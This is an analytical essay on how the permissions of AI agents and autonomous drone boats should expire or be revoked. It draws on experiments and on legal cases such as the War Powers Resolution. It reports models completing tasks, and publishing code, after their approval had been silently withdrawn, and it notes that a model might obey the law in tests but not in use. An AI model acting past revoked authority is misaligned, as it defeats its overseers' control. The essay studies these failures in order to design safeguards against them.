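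Santos-Grueiro tested how AI models behave when no software stops them. Five models carried out 18 tasks under a written instruction to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
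|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused some of the runs.

In many of the runs without a signal, the model had no way to learn of the change, so those results look worse than they are. In 14 of each model's 36 runs, though, the model could have discovered the change with its ordinary tools, and GPT still went ahead in 8 of these and Sonnet in 9. The status tool helped GPT most because GPT nearly always used it, while the other models checked in half of their runs or fewer.

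In a separate test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed software bugs and had approval to publish the code, but the experiment silently withdrew that approval before they could use it. When the publishing service did not check for approval, they published without it in all 12 runs. When the service did check, they never published without approval, and in 11 of 12 runs they followed their instructions and used a fallback site for which they had separate permission.

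These models mostly stopped when someone told them to, which is encouraging, but they were much less reliable at detecting on their own that their authorization had ended. If a defense secretary resigned, the permission layer would therefore have to register the change, even if the model was well behaved.

Until recently, researchers paid little attention to how an AI system's authorization ends. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-running agents, found that only 72 dealt with authority. The field had ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to withdraw them during use or let them expire. *ContractBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents respect deadlines and the expiry of credentials.

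Even the permission settings that users see may not match how an agent handles a request. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which tested commercial agents, includes a logged request from Claude to draft an email. The request was marked as needing no approval, although the user had set drafting to require approval.

### Training a model to stop

A permission layer controls only the actions that pass through it. An AI system that plans attacks for human crews could keep advising them after its authority ended, even if every weapon had a lock. Training the model to stop advising when its authority ends might help.

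O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can already reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability. They expect future agents to track changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on law-following AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

The Iran war would have been a hard case. An AI agent helping to run the naval blockade on May 1, 2026, could easily have checked the date. But to decide whether to stop, it would also have had to judge whether hostilities had "terminated", as Trump wrote to Congress, or were still imminent, as Goldsmith and Anderson thought. If the agent had asked government lawyers, they would presumably have given it Trump's answer. If it had decided for itself, a company's training choices might have halted a naval operation,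 which even some opponents of the war would find alarming. A permission layer with a fixed end date avoids this problem because it only has to compare the current time with that date.

Trained behavior is also harder to verify. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want proof that agents will obey the law before anyone entrusts them with government power. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) questions the technical side of the proposal. For example, a model might obey the law during tests but not in use.

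South and colleagues also find permissions written in plain language convenient but too ambiguous to be the only control. They prefer fixed rules about which data and tools an agent can reach. For the use of force, it would make sense to combine a layer of fixed rules with a law-following model. The layer would stop the model if it ignored its deadline, and the model might refuse to help someone disable the layer.

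### A secretary who leaves on day 20

Suppose a defense secretary signs the drone-boat authorization on March 1 and resigns 20 days later, on March 21. The authorization is a form of predelegation because it lets the boats attack without a new order. It does not replace permission from Congress, and if the boats enter hostilities, the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock runs separately.

How long the boats stay authorized depends on the design. The table assumes the Pentagon updates its record of office-holders within two hours.

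| Design | Boats in contact lose authority | Boats out of contact lose authority |
|---|---|---|
| End date only | April 30 | April 30 |
| End date and a revocation message | March 21, when the message arrives | April 30 |
| End date and 24-hour passes | By 2 p.m. on March 22 | By 2 p.m. on March 22 |

With daily passes, each boat needs the correct time, a list of trusted keys and a current pass, but no notice that the secretary has resigned. The server that issues the passes checks the record of who holds the office. If the secretary's own staff kept that record, they could delay entering the resignation. It would be safer to have an office the secretary does not control keep the record and a second office confirm each change.

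Under American law, the deputy secretary takes over the duties immediately when the secretary's post becomes vacant. The deputy could read the authorization and sign a new one within minutes, or decide that the boats should stop.

The record is harder to keep if two people claim the office. In November 2017 the departing head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau named a deputy to run the agency, while Trump appointed someone else, and both claimed to be acting director. A judge declined to block Trump's choice a few days later, but the deputy did not drop her lawsuit until July 2018. Software could not have settled who held the office. Under a rule that recognized whoever registered first, the record could list someone with no legal right to the job. If any objection suspended the permission instead, a dismissed secretary could disarm the boats by contesting the dismissal.

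For a cabinet post, the president's written confirmation could be enough for the record, with only defensive action allowed until it arrived. That rule would not work if the presidency itself were in dispute, a situation close to the kind of coup that Davidson and his co-authors fear.

If a boat's pass expires while it is out of contact, it could stop attacking, keep avoiding collisions and go to an agreed meeting point. It should not just switch off in a shipping lane. Directive 3000.09 already has a narrower rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has chosen. If communications fail, such weapons on unmanned craft must not start choosing new targets. Short passes give an enemy a reason to interrupt communications, so the Pentagon would have to weigh that risk against the risk of a boat obeying a former secretary.

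An attack could also come before the deputy has signed. Crewed ships could still defend themselves, and the president could sign an authorization instead. In the meantime, a separate permission, attached to the office so that a resignation would not end it, could let the boats return fire for a few days. But it would have to define returning fire by something the boats can measure, because a permission for "defensive" action might be interpreted as broadly as Trump used the word when he called the July 2026 strikes on Iran defensive.

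### Which political failures software would repeat

The main American time limits have failed in several ways. Software would prevent some of these failures and could make others more likely. Both claims about software are inferences, since nobody has tested such a system in a political dispute.

A signed authorization has a stated start and end, so its time limit doesn't depend on what counts as "hostilities". But a rule still has to specify which weapons need an authorization. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If Congress used that term without defining it, the Pentagon could say a given system was something else, much as Obama's lawyers said the bombing of Libya was not hostilities. A rule that applied to the weapon, whatever software was aiming it, would leave less room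 for this argument.

A ceasefire would not affect a permission that ends on April 30. But an official can sign a new permission in seconds. If the deputy secretary signed a fresh 60-day authorization on March 21, the boats could operate until May 20, 80 days after they started. Software could prevent this by capping the total days across all authorizations for the same enemy and area. *Provable Authority* includes total limits of this kind for ordinary transactions. Someone would still have to decide whether two operations were the same, and an official who wanted more time would have a reason to say they weren't.

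Software would probably make routine renewal a bigger problem. A boat that needs a new pass every hour would need 1,440 in 60 days, too many for a person to consider each one. This does little harm if the passes only confirm that a human decision still stands, but designers could let the 60-day authorization renew itself in the same way. Requiring a signature for each renewal may not help much. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people approve frequent requests without reading them. Even yearly renewals can become routine, as with the emergency of September 2001, which presidents have renewed every year.

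**Grandfathered activity.** Software can be much stricter here than the surveillance laws if it checks the permission at every action, because a task that began before the deadline then gets no special treatment. If it checks only at the start, any unfinished task can continue indefinitely after the deadline. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security notices about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In five of them, an approval stayed in effect after a change that should have stopped the action. One concerned an action that waited in a queue and ran after the owner had tightened the rules.

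Some activity has to continue after an authorization lapses. Nobody can call back a torpedo already in the water, and stopping some tasks halfway is more dangerous than finishing them. A permission layer could still allow a short list of actions to finish or wind down such tasks, much as the War Powers Resolution allows a 30-day extension for withdrawing forces safely.

Biden added the 2001 AUMF to his reports as another source of authority shortly after day 60, and some permission systems are designed to allow a similar move. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes one that keeps a shared agent running while at least one independent authorization remains valid. That makes sense in a company where two managers use the same agent. For the drone boats, the secretary's departure would change nothing if a regional commander had signed a broader permission.

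Santos-Grueiro's proposed rule also accepts an alternative permission, but only if it is complete and current. Nobody can combine an approval that is still in force but rests on outdated facts with up-to-date facts from a withdrawn approval. An authorization written this way could list exactly which enemies its signer had approved. Adding the Islamic State in 2014 would then have required a new signature rather than a legal opinion about its history with al-Qaeda.

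The people an end date restricts may also control it. Presidents' own lawyers decide what "hostilities" means, and the Pentagon would presumably own the permission layer, its clocks and its list of trusted keys. A president who wanted to avoid an end date could order engineers to change them. Some might refuse, but that safeguard weakens if AI agents take over the engineers' work. Surveillance laws have an outside check because they depend on companies that aren't part of the government. To get a similar check on weapons, Congress would have to give some control over the keys or the record of office-holders to people the president cannot dismiss, within the limits the Constitution sets. It could also require a log of every change to the layer, sent to its armed services committees.
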